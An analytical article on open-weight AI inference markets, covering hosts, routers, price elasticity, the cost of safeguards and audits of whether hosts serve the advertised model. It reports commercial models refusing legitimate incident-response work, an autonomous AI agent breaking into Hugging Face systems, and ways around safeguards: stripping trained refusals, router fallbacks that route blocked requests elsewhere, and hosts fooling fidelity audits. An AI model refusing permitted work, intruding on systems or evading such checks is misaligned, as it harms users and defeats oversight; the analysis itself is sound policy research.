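# Jurisdictional arbitrage in AI inference and the erosion of deployment safeguards

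## Open-weight models, their hosts and the safeguards each controls

Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing where to locate, incorporate or register a business so that it falls under lighter rules while serving the same customers. Shipowners do this when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia. Some writers on technology policy expect AI companies to do the same with inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce output.

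Customers use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, through an account, and the model never leaves the company's control, as Ferrari (2026) explains in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the trained numerical parameters that determine its output, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include training data and code, which are not needed to run a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined met the formal open-source definition's requirement for information about training data.

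They are also very large. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any laptop has. So most people who want to use such a model pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own or rented machines and sells access to it. Because the weights are public, many hosts in many countries can sell access to the same model. Customers often buy through a router, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts. OpenRouter, a prominent router, offered more than 500 models from more than 80 hosts in August 2026, according to Contrary Research's *OpenRouter*.

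### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

Chinese laboratories have made the strongest open-weight models since 2025. Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen lead the field. *Hugging Face报告*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), cites a count of more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen alone.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models range from about three to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score in early September. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which publishes *Open-weight models*, estimated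 the average lag at four months in May and the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a cyber lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend heavily on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* pooled 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model toward questions they have seen, so the shorter estimates probably understate the lag somewhat. Even if the longer estimates are right, a host anywhere in the world can sell roughly what the leading closed companies were selling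 within the past year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that generated Anthropic's revenue.

### The path of a request

Suppose a software company builds a writing assistant on an open-weight model and buys inference through OpenRouter. One of its users types a question.

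The company receives the question first. It knows the user's account, can keep a copy of the text, and can refuse to forward it. If it forwards the question, it may attach an identifier for that user, though nothing requires it to.

The request next reaches the router, where the encryption that protects it in transit usually ends. The router's operator can therefore read the prompt and later the answer, as Wang and Tian (2026) point out in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*. The operator also picks the host and writes the log. All of this gives a dishonest operator many opportunities for abuse. Wang and Tian cite a measurement of 428 commodity routers in which researchers found malicious code injected into responses and, in one case, a transfer out of a wallet they had set up as bait.

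OpenRouter records metadata on every request, such as length and delay. It says it keeps the text only if the customer opts in, if its screening of requests in transit flags possible child sexual abuse material, or if the request goes to an endpoint where OpenRouter or the host may retain text to prevent abuse. OpenRouter can also block requests, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a third-party archive of contract terms, quotes a clause that lets it do so without notice for any input it judges objectionable.

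OpenRouter then chooses a host. Its *Provider Routing* documentation lists the factors in the default choice: the host's effective price, its output speed, how long it takes to start answering, how often it turns requests away for lack of capacity, how often it fails, and whether its calls to outside tools are well formed. The list does not include the host's safeguards or country. A 2025 version of the documentation said that OpenRouter spread requests across hosts while "prioritizing price". Customers can choose to always use the cheapest host, or exclude hosts that store user data, which the default allows. Those on business plans can keep processing inside the EU or the US.

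The host receives the text of the question but little information about who asked it. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that when a host requires a user identity, the router sends a hashed one (a scrambled code that stays the same for the same user) and never the original. If the software company attached no identifier, all its users share one code, and a host that blocks a single abuser may cut off the whole company. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar arrangement at another router. A host can therefore block a repeat offender by code, but it must leave the router or the software company to check who that person is.

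Within those limits, the host has the most power of anyone on the path. It can filter, log, slow down or reject the question, and it decides which version of the model answers. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), a buyer using a third-party host cannot know whether the model running is the advertised one or a modified or substituted variant.

The model then answers or refuses. Its response goes back through the host, which may filter it, and then through the router, which can also read it, before reaching the software company and its user.

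When another firm hosts an open-weight model, the developer doesn't see the prompts and cannot ban users, even if, like Moonshot or Z.ai, it may also sell access to the model itself. Nor can it recall a copy that someone has already downloaded, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The developer of a closed model usually handles every exchange between the user and the model, so it can intervene. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company may withhold an answer from a user it finds suspicious while it runs further checks, and drop the request if it fails them.

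### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards at the host

A model-level safeguard is protection trained into the weights, chiefly the refusal of harmful requests. Every copy of the weights includes it until someone alters that copy. A host-level safeguard is protection added by whoever runs the model, such as filters, customer identity checks, logging, abuse monitoring and account bans. Anyone who has published weights can remove the trained refusals, often easily, as AISI notes. AISI's testers met few refusals to begin with, and safeguards hardly hindered their cyber evaluations of recent open models.

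By contrast, a freshly downloaded model has no host-level safeguards. A host must build or buy each one and then pay to keep it running. Dropping these safeguards mostly means never adding them, which takes no technical skill and does not make the product worse in any way an ordinary customer would notice. A host may still have business reasons to keep some.

| Host-level safeguard | What a host does to drop it | Business reason to keep it anyway |
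|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | Switches off the classifier | Some customers need clean output for their own users |
| Identity checks | Accepts any account that pays | Payment fraud |
| Logging and abuse monitoring | Stores nothing, reviews nothing | Debugging and billing disputes |
| Rate limits | Raises the cap | Scarce computing capacity |
| Account bans | Leaves accounts open | Stolen keys and unpaid bills |

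Logging is hard to judge as a safeguard because many customers want less of it. OpenRouter sorts hosts into tiers by what they keep. Under the strictest, zero retention, the host does not routinely store anything after processing a request. A law firm might insist on zero retention, but it leaves the host no stored text in which to look for patterns of abuse later. OpenRouter therefore has a separate tier for hosts that may keep text solely to prevent abuse. A host may keep few logs to cut costs or to offer privacy to customers who want it, and outsiders cannot tell which.

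In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use and found that fifteen, including output filters, rate limits and authenticated accounts, already had commercial versions in production. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google's Vertex AI keeps its own for 90. But Ansari took this evidence from four large American vendors, and the mechanisms count as ready only if the host cooperates. The ratings therefore show that a host could run these safeguards, but not whether small hosts of open models do.

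An incident from July 2026 illustrates how much depends on who runs a model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Its responders wanted AI help to sort through more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that they first tried leading models behind commercial services, which refused requests containing real attack commands, and then finished the job with GLM 5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face did not name the services, so outsiders cannot tell whether the refusals came from the models' training or from filters in front of them. In either case, the responders had a legitimate reason to want fewer safeguards than the commercial services would give them, so demand for a permissive host is not proof of bad intent.

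### The claim in five steps

The worry about arbitrage in inference is really a chain of separate claims, each of which could be true or false on its own:

1. Safeguards cost hosts money.
2. Buyers choose on price.
3. Hosts can operate from a country with lighter rules.
4. The law of that country is what binds them.
5. Other countries loosen their rules in response.

Deployment safeguards can erode within a single country. If filters and human reviewers cost money and buyers look only at price, hosts that skip them will win customers wherever the law doesn't require them. Location matters only when a government requires safeguards and its law doesn't apply to hosts abroad. A host that must obey the law of its customers' country can't avoid the requirement by moving.

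Under the last claim, arbitrage becomes a race to the bottom, in which governments or firms lower their standards because rivals have done so. This need not follow from the other claims. A few permissive countries could host part of the market for years while all others kept their rules. That would let some users avoid safeguards, perhaps with serious consequences, but the general standard would not have fallen. Firms could also lower their standards in response to one another while governments left the rules unchanged, with hosts everywhere cutting back safeguards that the law leaves optional.

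Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, made an early statement of the claim for AI in *Offshore* (2023), a Lawfare essay that predicted "a never ending chain" of opportunities for jurisdictional arbitrage if countries began to regulate AI effectively. It mainly compares this to offshore finance, where a trust in Liechtenstein can own a company in Jersey that controls others in the Cayman Islands, so that no single authority can see the whole structure. In Nussbaum's imagined AI equivalent, a firm wants to sell election misinformation that its home country forbids it to make, so a holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, runs it in a rented data center in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey.

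That firm is an evader, deliberately looking for a place that will allow what it wants to do. The five-step claim requires much less, since an ordinary buyer who picks the cheapest option without thinking about safeguards would be enough to start the sequence. Nussbaum comes closer to this version when describing how jurisdictions compete for business, including American states (Delaware for incorporation, South Dakota for trusts), and how a patchwork of rules encourages a "race to the bottom" in compliance.

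The essay argues by analogy and offers no data. Its only example of an AI company reacting to a regulator is OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy. In that case a firm left a strict market, whereas arbitrage would mean serving that market from a laxer jurisdiction. There was little to measure in June 2023, though. Nussbaum acknowledged that the most effective systems then belonged to large firms with reputations to protect, and predicted that models would shrink and spread to less constrained organizations. Models have since spread, but the leading ones have not shrunk, and hosting Kimi K3 takes a lot of hardware at a physical site.

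Nussbaum also makes a comparison with shipping, where owners register vessels in small countries under what critics call flags of convenience to escape safety, tax and labor rules. Nussbaum argues that if owners can do this with objects as large and easy to track as ships, controlling virtual assets must be harder still. That may be true, but the essay doesn't mention that a cargo ship has to enter the ports of the countries it trades with, whatever flag it flies, and that inspectors can board it there.

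## Price competition between hosts and the cost of a safeguard

Hosts charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than an English word, and quote prices per million tokens. The first two steps of the claim hold only if a safeguard noticeably raises the cost of those tokens and buyers respond to the difference.

### Many hosts for one model

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, because it publishes prices and usage that other sellers keep private. For *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected OpenRouter's public pages, including older versions from the Internet Archive. From April 2025 those pages showed how many tokens each of a model's ten largest hosts processed, so the economists could compare companies selling the same model. They checked several results against Microsoft's records of what firms bought through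 its Azure cloud.

Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025, including any that had since left. Most of the new hosts joined to sell open models. In the month to December 6, 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each and 137 had only one, so competition between hosts is intense for a few popular models and absent for most of the rest. Closed models usually have a single host. When several companies sell the same closed model, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's, they charge almost the same price, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to their contracts with the developer.

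Hosts charge very different prices for the same open model. Demirer and colleagues measured the spread with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the hosts' prices divided by their average), which was close to zero for closed models and reached 1.7 for some open ones. Hosts of open models also changed prices more often, in 5.5% of weeks compared with 1.8% for closed models.

That spread suggests that buyers don't simply take the lowest price, or the expensive hosts would have lost their business. Some buyers pay for speed. About 14% of hosts produced text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model, and faster hosts charged more. Prices had no statistically significant link to the other qualities the economists measured, such as the delay before an answer begins. Some of the remaining price gap may arise because some hosts run a more heavily compressed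 version of the model.

### The shift from closed to open models

Demirer and colleagues estimated that open models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same score on an index of benchmarks. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis kept the estimate of about 90% in the version they wrote for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that for most of 2025, closed models handled an average of 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and accounted for more than 95% of spending, at about six times the price of open models. Customers often paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue suggested several possible reasons, including the trouble of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but could not separate their effects. Their data covered just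 under 1% of the inference market.

Open models then gained share quickly. They had 25% of tokens in the August 2025 to February 2026 sample used in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), and 69% by early June 2026, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026). On the router Vercel, open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026, their first majority there, while the average price per token fell by 23%, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

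Mozilla gave a lower figure in July 2026, putting open models at roughly a third of usage and 4% of revenue. But Carey notes in *Mozilla Report* that Mozilla's analysis drew on OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token dataset, which ends in November 2025. The revenue figure is still a useful caution, because models that process most of the tokens can earn a small share of the revenue.

OpenRouter handled about 3 trillion tokens a week in August 2025, according to Lisk's data. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* reported 210 trillion for the week ending November 22, 2026, of which Chinese models processed 111 trillion. In early December, a single DeepSeek model processed 77.8 trillion in a week, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

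OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and startups, who switch more readily than large firms, so these shares don't describe the whole market. Still, competition between hosts of open models now affects most router traffic, up from a minority in 2025.

### How a router weighs price

A router can compare hosts' prices on every request, while a customer who buys directly from a host may compare them only when choosing a supplier. According to OpenRouter's guide to its default method, the router ranks any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds behind the stable ones. It then picks at random among the cheapest stable hosts, with odds proportional to the inverse square of the price, and keeps the other hosts as fallbacks.

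In OpenRouter's example, three hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. The $1 host is nine times as likely as the $3 host to get a request first, because OpenRouter weights hosts by the inverse square of their price. If all three are stable, they get about 73%, 18% and 8% of requests.

The formula also determines how many requests a host gains by cutting its price. Suppose ten hosts charge the same price and one of them cuts it by 5%. Its chance of receiving each request rises from 10% to about 11%, so it gets nearly a tenth more requests. For a small host, each 1% change in price changes its number of requests by about 2%.

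The formula does not apply if a customer asks for the cheapest host every time, sorts hosts by speed or lists them in a fixed order. When a request involves outside tools, as requests from software agents usually do, OpenRouter ranks hosts into tiers by how well they handle tool calls and considers price only within each tier.

OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* documentation lists the conditions a customer can set, including a maximum price, a preferred speed and a limit on how far the host has compressed the model. None concerns misuse filters, abuse monitoring or identity checks. A customer who wants those safeguards has to find out which hosts have them and then name those hosts one by one.

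Customers can also list backup models. If the first model returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next, and by default a moderation flag counts as an error. The customer pays only for the model that answers. A host whose filter blocks a request can therefore lose the sale to a competitor within seconds, and the customer may not notice.

### Switching between models and switching between hosts

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity customers buy for each 1% change in price. At an elasticity of -1, a 1% price cut increases the quantity sold by about 1%. Published estimates for AI differ widely, largely because most of them measure how customers switch between models. The claim about safeguards depends on how customers switch between hosts of the same model.

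The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z. They plotted each model's usage against its price and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But better models tend to cost more and attract more use, which hides much of the effect of price.

Lisk tried to deal with that problem in a student thesis at New York University. Prices of individual models barely moved during the sample period, so Lisk grouped models by developer and tier (flagship, balanced or value) and used the number and quality of competing models to isolate price changes not caused by demand. The resulting elasticity was -0.78, but it depends on a guess about how much buying happens outside OpenRouter, and a different guess gave -1.10. A more robust result was that when an open product's price rises, customers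 move to other open products about 15 times as readily as to closed ones, and closed products show the same pattern. Hosts of open models therefore compete mainly with one another.

OpenAI ran something closer to an experiment when it discounted the new models GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna on OpenRouter from July 27 to August 14, 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold at a discount of 60% for most of the period, and daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold at a discount of 90%. Use of Sol, a sister model that launched on the same day and stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. The implied price elasticities are very roughly -1.9 for Terra and -1.1 for Luna. About three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other developers, and about a third of the customers who had tried them were still using them in the six days after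 the discounts ended. Promotion and novelty probably explain some of the increase.

Switching hosts is easier than switching models because the customer keeps, at least in principle, the same model, and a router can make the change without the customer requesting it. Switching models changes the answers and may require the customer to rewrite and retest prompts. Estimates of switching between models could therefore badly understate switching between hosts.

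Demirer and colleagues estimated how strongly customers respond to price differences between hosts. They compared hosts of the same open model on the same day, using 32,539 daily observations, and controlled for each host's lasting advantages. The price elasticity of demand was -1.11 (standard error 0.22). When they ignored differences between models, the estimate was half as large, for the same reason that the *State of AI* figure is so low. The -1.11 estimate reflects day-to-day changes, and customers might respond more over months.

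Demirer and colleagues point out that some of this price sensitivity comes from OpenRouter's algorithm rather than its customers. The inverse-square formula alone would give a small host an elasticity near -2. The measured elasticity is about half that, which suggests that many customers name their host or rank hosts by something other than price, though the formula also produces a weaker response for hosts that already have a large share. At the measured elasticity, a host that raises its price by a tenth loses roughly a tenth of its sales, which is a real penalty but far from losing everything to the cheapest competitor.

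### What a safeguard costs

A filter is usually a small separate model that reads the prompt and the answer and judges whether they are harmful. What hosts charge for a general-purpose model of similar size gives a rough idea of the cost. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data from November 2025, Qwen 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, cost 5.2 cents per million tokens. That probably overstates the cost of a filter, since the price includes the host's profit and a filter writes almost nothing. (Reading a token costs less than producing one.)

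The filter's cost of five cents is a heavier burden on hosts of the cheapest models, where competition is also strongest. DeepSeek V3, a popular open model, cost 39 cents per million tokens in the same data, and Carey cites 40 cents as the 2026 price for inference at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Five cents is about 13% of a 40-cent price. It is 7% of 73 cents, the median in Aubakirova and colleagues' comparison of uses, and 2.5% of $2.

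A safety filter can also reduce a host's sales by slowing its answers. Demirer and colleagues found that a host lost about 1.3% of its token volume when the delay before an answer grew by 10%, so a filter that delays the first word slightly reduces usage. Filtering agents' requests could be a larger expense, because agents resend the same long conversation with every step. Hosts give deep discounts on text they have already processed, and a filter that rereads the whole conversation each time would take up a much larger share of the discounted price.

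Identity checks and human review are different because much of their cost is fixed. Even at a host with few flagged cases, someone has to read what the filter flags and decide whether to ban an account. Suppose this takes three employees and a contract with an identity-checking company, at $500,000 a year in total, though part of the real cost would grow with the number of customers. At 40 cents per million tokens, a host that processes 1 trillion tokens a month earns $4.8 million a year, so these costs take about 10% of its revenue. They would take about 1% of revenue at a host that processes 10 trillion tokens a month, and would exceed the revenue of a host that processes 100 billion.

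OpenRouter handles about 900 trillion tokens a month, so a host that handles 1 trillion would be small. If that host sells mainly through routers, it also gets less for the money it spends on identity checks, because it can check only its direct customers.

### When dropping a safeguard pays

A host that cares only about profit drops a safeguard, or never adds it, when

saving + profit on sales gained > expected liability + profit on customers lost.

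The host with 1 trillion tokens a month saves $600,000 a year on the filter and $500,000 on staff and checks, for a total of $1.1 million.

Gaining sales through lower prices is a weaker reason to drop a filter than the race-to-the-bottom story suggests. Suppose a host charges 40 cents per million tokens and makes 12 cents of profit after paying for the filter. Without the filter, it would make 17 cents at the same price, or 12 cents if it cut the price to 35 cents. The price cut is more profitable only if it raises sales by more than about 42%. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity implies a rise of about 16%, and OpenRouter's formula implies about 31% for a small host. On these numbers, the host would make the most profit by dropping the filter and still charging 40 cents.

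Some customers always choose the cheapest host, so a one-cent difference in price can win or lose all of their business. Over time, new hosts may also push prices down until companies that pay for safeguards can no longer cover their costs, in which case price competition works mainly by determining which hosts survive.

Expected liability is the chance that a court or regulator holds the host responsible, multiplied by what that would cost. A $20 million penalty would outweigh a saving of $1.1 million a year only if its yearly chance were above about 5%. For a host ten times as large, which saves $6.5 million a year, the chance would have to be above about one in three. Small hosts therefore seem easier to deter, but only up to a point, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying and any penalty beyond what it owns has no further deterrent effect. The chance also depends on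 whether the customers' law reaches the host at all, which is covered in the claim's third and fourth steps.

The table shows how many customers a host could lose before dropping all these safeguards cost it more than it saved. The calculation excludes liability and assumes that the host keeps 30% of its price after paying for the filter but before paying the $500,000 in fixed costs.

| Tokens a month | Break-even loss of customers at $0.40 per million | Break-even loss at $2 per million |
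|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | Loses money with the safeguards | 72% |
| 1 trillion | 54% | 14% |
| 10 trillion | 32% | 8% |

A thinner margin strengthens the temptation. If the host with 10 trillion tokens had a 10% margin instead of 30% at the lower price, it could lose 60% of its customers and still make more profit.

Small hosts of cheap models therefore meet the condition most easily, especially if they sell through routers, where customers cannot select for misuse safeguards. Dropping the filter would also attract customers to some hosts. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-model use was roleplay and storytelling, and some of those users probably want fiction that a filter would block.

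Big cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models for firms that also buy storage, databases and other services from them, so losing a customer over a scandal would cost them far more than the profit on inference. A developer that sells access to its own model also has a reputation to protect. Large specialist hosts are harder to place, because they sell the same cheap models as small hosts but have more business customers to lose.

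### Whether business buyers pay for safeguards

Business customers may pay for a host they can trust, which would let safeguards survive wherever those customers are. Some evidence supports this. Buyers who paid six times as much for closed models in 2025 were paying for something besides benchmark scores, and Demirer and colleagues suggest it could be brand reputation, privacy or customer support. Customers have also paid OpenRouter a 5.5% fee on the credits they buy, mostly for convenience, and that is close to what a filter would add to a mid-priced model.

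Established firms also seem less eager to switch. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. On Azure, whose customers are probably larger and older companies, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90% of their use. Carey reports that many businesses still struggle to put open models into production, so the customers most likely to care about safeguards may be underrepresented among buyers of open models so far.

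However, none of these studies separates safeguards against misuse from quality, reliability or privacy. The shift toward open models in 2026 also suggests that whatever kept router customers paying the premium was weaker than it looked a year earlier.

Whether a customer will pay for a safeguard depends partly on whom it protects. A company that puts a chatbot in front of its own customers has good reason to pay for a filter that blocks offensive answers. It gains much less from the host's checks on other buyers, because those checks protect strangers. It may even pay extra for zero data retention, which makes abuse harder to detect. A host can satisfy such a company by selling the filter as an option, but anyone who wants to misuse the model can then leave it off.

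## How hosts of the same model differ in practice

Hosts can quietly cut costs on the model itself, just as they can on filters, and researchers have measured the cuts to the model much more thoroughly than they have measured safeguards.

### Savings that buyers cannot see

One such saving is quantization, storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Rounding them to 8 bits halves the memory they occupy, and rounding them to 4 bits cuts it to a quarter. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits instead of 1.4 at 4 bits, so rounding greatly reduces the number of chips a host has to buy or rent. The rounded model gives slightly different answers, and sometimes worse ones.

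A dishonest seller can go further and run a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, in which the seller answers every request with a cheaper model, from dilution, in which it does so for only some requests. Dilution is harder to catch because many of the answers still come from the advertised model.

Buyers can't check which version of a model answers them, so hosting has what economists call a lemons problem, after used cars whose defects only the seller knows about. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't observe, so hosts that cut quality can charge less and take business from those that don't. On OpenRouter, one of ten equally priced hosts could quantize the model, cut its price by 20% and so raise its chance of receiving each request from 10% to about 15%, at the expense of the nine hosts that kept the model intact. OpenRouter's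 customers can set a limit on quantization, but it helps only when hosts declare their precision, and many don't.

Researchers began testing hosts from the outside in 2024, when Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed model equality testing. An auditor sends the same prompts to a host and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from one source. The method flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each one host's version of one model) for Meta's Llama models, according to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Those models are now old, but later audits have built on the same idea.

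### Price, speed and reliability on AI Ping

AI Ping is a Chinese service that measures hosts and routes requests among them. Li, He and colleagues (2026) analyzed its records from October to December 2025 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* They combined a sample of request logs with listed prices, tests of 18 hosts' interfaces and continuous timing. The service listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek V3.1. About 89% of requests came from within China.

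Most hosts' list prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own. Speed, the length of text a host would accept and how often requests stalled, among other things, varied much more. Some hosts handled more than a million calls with under 0.3% slow responses, while others with less traffic approached 5%. Li and colleagues did not publish the threshold for a slow response, so outsiders cannot reproduce those rates.

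Listed prices on AI Ping cluster around the developer's, whereas Demirer and colleagues found wide price gaps between hosts of the same open model on OpenRouter. When prices cluster this way, a host that cuts costs can keep the saving as profit, and its customers have no low price to make them suspicious. Price was also not the main concern of AI Ping's customers, since 77% of default routing settings favored performance.

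Hosts also differed in how they handled errors. Some returned an empty answer with a success code, so a customer's software can't distinguish a crash from a filter that deleted the text.

Li and colleagues work for QingCheng.AI, the company behind AI Ping, and they disclose this conflict of interest. It matters most for their two estimates of the benefits of routing, since both could help sell the company's product. Routing about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan, 38% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the official price. For DeepSeek V3.2, routing raised average output speed by about 90%. Neither estimate includes a check that the chosen hosts answered as well as the official service. The 38% saving also shows that prices did not cluster for every model, because some hosts must have charged far less than the official price for Qwen3-32B.

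Li and colleagues did not test whether any host ran the exact model it named. They list "safety wrappers" among the things that can differ between hosts, but they did not measure any.

### Tencent's test of seven routes

In *Ventor-QTest* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested whether hosts matched the original. In August 2026 they compared seven ways of buying the same version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The reference was DeepSeek's own API (the interface through which software calls a model). Three others were the Chinese clouds of Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance. They reached the remaining three, StreamLake, DeepInfra and DigitalOcean, through OpenRouter.

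Their first measure uses 12 prompts that ask the model to pick a digit, as if at random, from a short list. DeepSeek's API reveals the probability it assigns to each digit. The other hosts don't have to reveal anything, because the testers ask each one the same question 50 times and count the answers. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ q × ln(q / p),

where p is the official probability of a digit, q is the host's estimated probability, and the sum runs over the digits on the list. D is zero when the two match. If the official model picked evenly between two digits and a host's copy split them 80 to 20, D would be about 0.19. Small samples produce a positive score even for a perfect copy, so the testers simulate that effect and subtract it.

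The second measure is for finding rarer lapses. Each host writes a 500-token text on 20 occasions. The testers use DeepSeek's API to score how surprising each token is, then compare that with the surprise expected if the official model had written the text. The table gives the level that a host exceeded in only about one run in 20. The last column gives the share of 89 tasks completed on Terminal-Bench, a test of software agents.

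| Route | Digit test (average D) | Long-text drift (95th percentile) | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | -0.001 | 0.025 | 53.9% |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.020 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.054 | 37.1% |
| ByteDance (Ark) | 0.159 | 0.026 | 59.6% |
| Baidu (Qianfan) | 0.188 | 0.017 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.048 | 58.4% |
| Alibaba (Aliyun) | 0.570 | 0.022 | 50.6% |

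All six outside hosts differed from the official API on the digit test by far more than chance would explain. DeepInfra, the only one that declared its precision (8 bits), had the smallest deviation, though DigitalOcean's was almost the same. Lower precision isn't always the host's choice. Wu and colleagues note that Moonshot's deployment guide for Kimi K2 uses 8-bit weights, and that even these need at least 16 high-end chips.

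The deviations were a poor predictor of how useful each service was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, every service scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, with overlapping margins of error. Alibaba's cloud deviated most on the digits but completed nearly as many Terminal-Bench tasks as the official service, and ByteDance's completed more.

DigitalOcean was the exception, completing 83% of the shortest tasks and only 14% of the longest, while five of the other routes averaged 76% and 28%. But 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so slow service could explain much of the gap without any change to the model. Wu and colleagues also ran the benchmark and the fidelity probes at different times.

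The digit test costs about a third of a cent per host, and the testers released their data. But it covers only 12 prompts in one period, and a host that recognized the prompts could answer them with the real model and send other customers to a cheaper one. Tencent competes in cloud computing with Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, and the paper has no conflict-of-interest statement, though none of the seven routes was Tencent's own.

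### Differences without a cheaper model

A host can fail a fidelity test even if it hasn't changed the model's weights. Many hosts add a system prompt, standing instructions that the customer doesn't see, which changes the model's wording. Wang and colleagues, who developed AgentProv, ran unmodified copies of five models with added system prompts. Model equality testing wrongly judged the models to be different in 67% of comparisons, and a newer test based on ranking answers did so in 53%.

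Wang and colleagues' alternative test identifies a model by the tools it picks, not by its wording. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and records which one it picks over 20 scenarios with 50 tries each. Different models tend to pick different tools, and added instructions rarely change this. The test separated all 630 pairs of different models and wrongly rejected only 7% of the genuine copies with added prompts. Wang and colleagues also examined nine endpoints on OpenRouter, and token counts at five of them suggested that the host had added a hidden prompt.

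Hidden prompts could therefore explain some of the deviations in Tencent's digit test, which also relies on the text of answers. A host may also use a hidden prompt to tell the model to refuse certain requests, and this safeguard can make the host look less faithful than one that adds nothing.

The clearest evidence on quantization by commercial hosts comes from *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), which measured 19 endpoints of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The six that ran at 8 bits or carried labels such as "Turbo" scored 5.5 points lower on a mathematics test than the 13 classed as 16-bit, and 9 points lower on problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition. There was no gap on simpler general-knowledge tests. The blended price, which combines the charges for reading and writing text, ranged from 20 to 65 cents per million tokens.

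Gao and colleagues identified the six from the hosts' own labels, although they present this as detecting undisclosed quantization. They showed that a test can tell the two groups apart, which is useful but isn't evidence of concealment. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gap of 9 points is about three problems. The cause of the gap is also unclear, because OpenAI originally published most of this model's weights in a 4-bit format, and a 16-bit copy can't be more precise than that original.

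### Does a cheaper copy refuse less?

A model's refusals depend on its weights, so rounding the weights could make it refuse less reliably. Laboratory tests suggest that the effect is small at 8 bits and unpredictable at 4. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), 8-bit rounding cut the share of safe answers from 92.9% to 92.4% for Google's Gemma-7B and from 83.3% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

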